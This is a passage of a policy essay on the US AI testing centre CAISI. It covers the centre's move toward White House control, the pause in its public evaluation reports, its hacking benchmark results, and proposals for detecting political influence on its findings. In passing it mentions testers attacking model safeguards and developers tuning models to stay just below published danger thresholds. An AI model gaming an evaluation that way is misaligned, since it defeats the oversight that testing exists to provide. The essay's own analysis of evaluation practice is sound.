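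Its reporting line has changed as well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who say the centre's officials were asked to report to the White House informally. Neither article says that the centre was formally moved out of the Commerce Department.

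### What the centre still publishes

In June 2026 administration officials, including Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order on AI testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the decision came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally.

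Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should have an important role and that foreign adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that businesses had benefited from CAISI's warnings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

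CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, three weeks after Budd's letter, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on July 23. NIST now lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It also lists a set of practices for handling incidents during AI testing and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful or useful tasks, open for comment until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

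All the models named in NIST's 2026 items are Chinese. But public assessments devoted to American models were already rare before the pause. The last ones on NIST's list appear to be joint tests with the UK from late 2024, although CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The June order probably matters less for any regular series it ended than for the reports the public might have received as American models became more dangerous.

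The reports on Chinese models still include some results for American models, which CAISI uses for comparison. UK AISI and CAISI report that the most capable US models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. In a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, those US models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

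Khanna complains that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer include results on censorship and Chinese government propaganda. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study both and publish "as appropriate". It isn't clear whether CAISI dropped those tests or ran them and withheld the results. Withholding the results would be more troubling, since a busy centre could have good reasons to drop the tests and give priority to hacking.

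### The case for staying close to the White House

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre's tests had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable, and a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer. An evaluator whose findings reach the president's advisers has a better chance of affecting a decision than one that only publishes its reports online.

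The argument about influence is plausible, but there is little evidence yet for the one about money. The administration asked for a larger 2027 budget months before the October move, and Congress has not settled the amount.

An evaluator can be close to political leaders and keep publishing, as AISI does. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer. AISI still publishes its hacking results, including a long account of its own accident in July. The greater threat to CAISSI's independence is that the White House can decide which results the public sees.

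Secrecy has a stronger justification. A report that explains how testers got a model to break into a network could help criminals do the same, and a published danger threshold would let a developer tune its model to stay just below it. But the government can publish scores while withholding prompts, harnesses and attack details. It did this in its report on Kimi K3, which included hacking results for stronger American models. If those figures were safe to release in July, security is a poor reason to withhold all similar figures from a report that is mainly about an American model.

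CAISI could publish the score, token budget and model version soon after release, and describe its methods only after the developer had fixed the problem. It could give congressional committees the full report straight away. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already publishes its crash-test results, though these are much less likely to teach someone how to cause harm.

Writing CAISSI into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre. The bill that would do this also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Departments of Energy, Defense or State. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth, and that could conflict with testing American products strictly.

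A law may not keep the reports public, however. Congress created the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office in the 1980s and gave it responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has now also ended the office's public reports. A law for CAISSI should therefore require publication by a fixed date and allow officials to remove only specific kinds of information.

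### How to tell whether dependence changed a result

No public evidence shows that political pressure has changed one of CAISI's scores, and the best available comparison, with UK AISI's results, is reassuring. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion with its own short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI placed GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5. The two institutes work together, so their results aren't completely independent, but they answer to different governments.

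A disagreement between them would need careful reading. CAISI's score for V4 Pro on software repair had a margin of error of 2.8 points. If two testers each had that margin, the difference between their scores would have one of about four:

√(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0

A larger gap could still come from different harnesses or token budgets, so the testers should exchange set-ups and rerun the model. If the gap remained and always favoured models that one government wanted to promote, political influence would become a serious explanation.

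Documents would provide more direct evidence. CAISI could give the Commerce Department's inspector general its list of planned tests before testing began and its staff's draft report when testing ended. The inspector general could then see whether officials had removed a test after learning the result or softened a conclusion without a technical reason. This would also settle Khanna's question about the missing propaganda results.

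To test whether payment from developers affects auditors' findings, CAISSI could randomly assign some models to auditors paid by developers and others to auditors paid from a common fund, then repeat a sample of both groups' tests. If the developer-paid auditors missed dangerous abilities more often, the payments would be a likely cause. The clearest sign that borrowed tools affect findings would be attacks repeatedly succeeding in an evaluator's own harness after failing in the developer's.

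CAISI gave a favourable verdict on Anthropic's safeguards just before the government lifted its export controls in June. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff had been pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. The verdict may well have been right, but it also suited the officials who wanted access restored. As a first step, CAISI could let AISI repeat the tests and publish how many hours each team spent attacking the safeguards and how many of its attacks worked.
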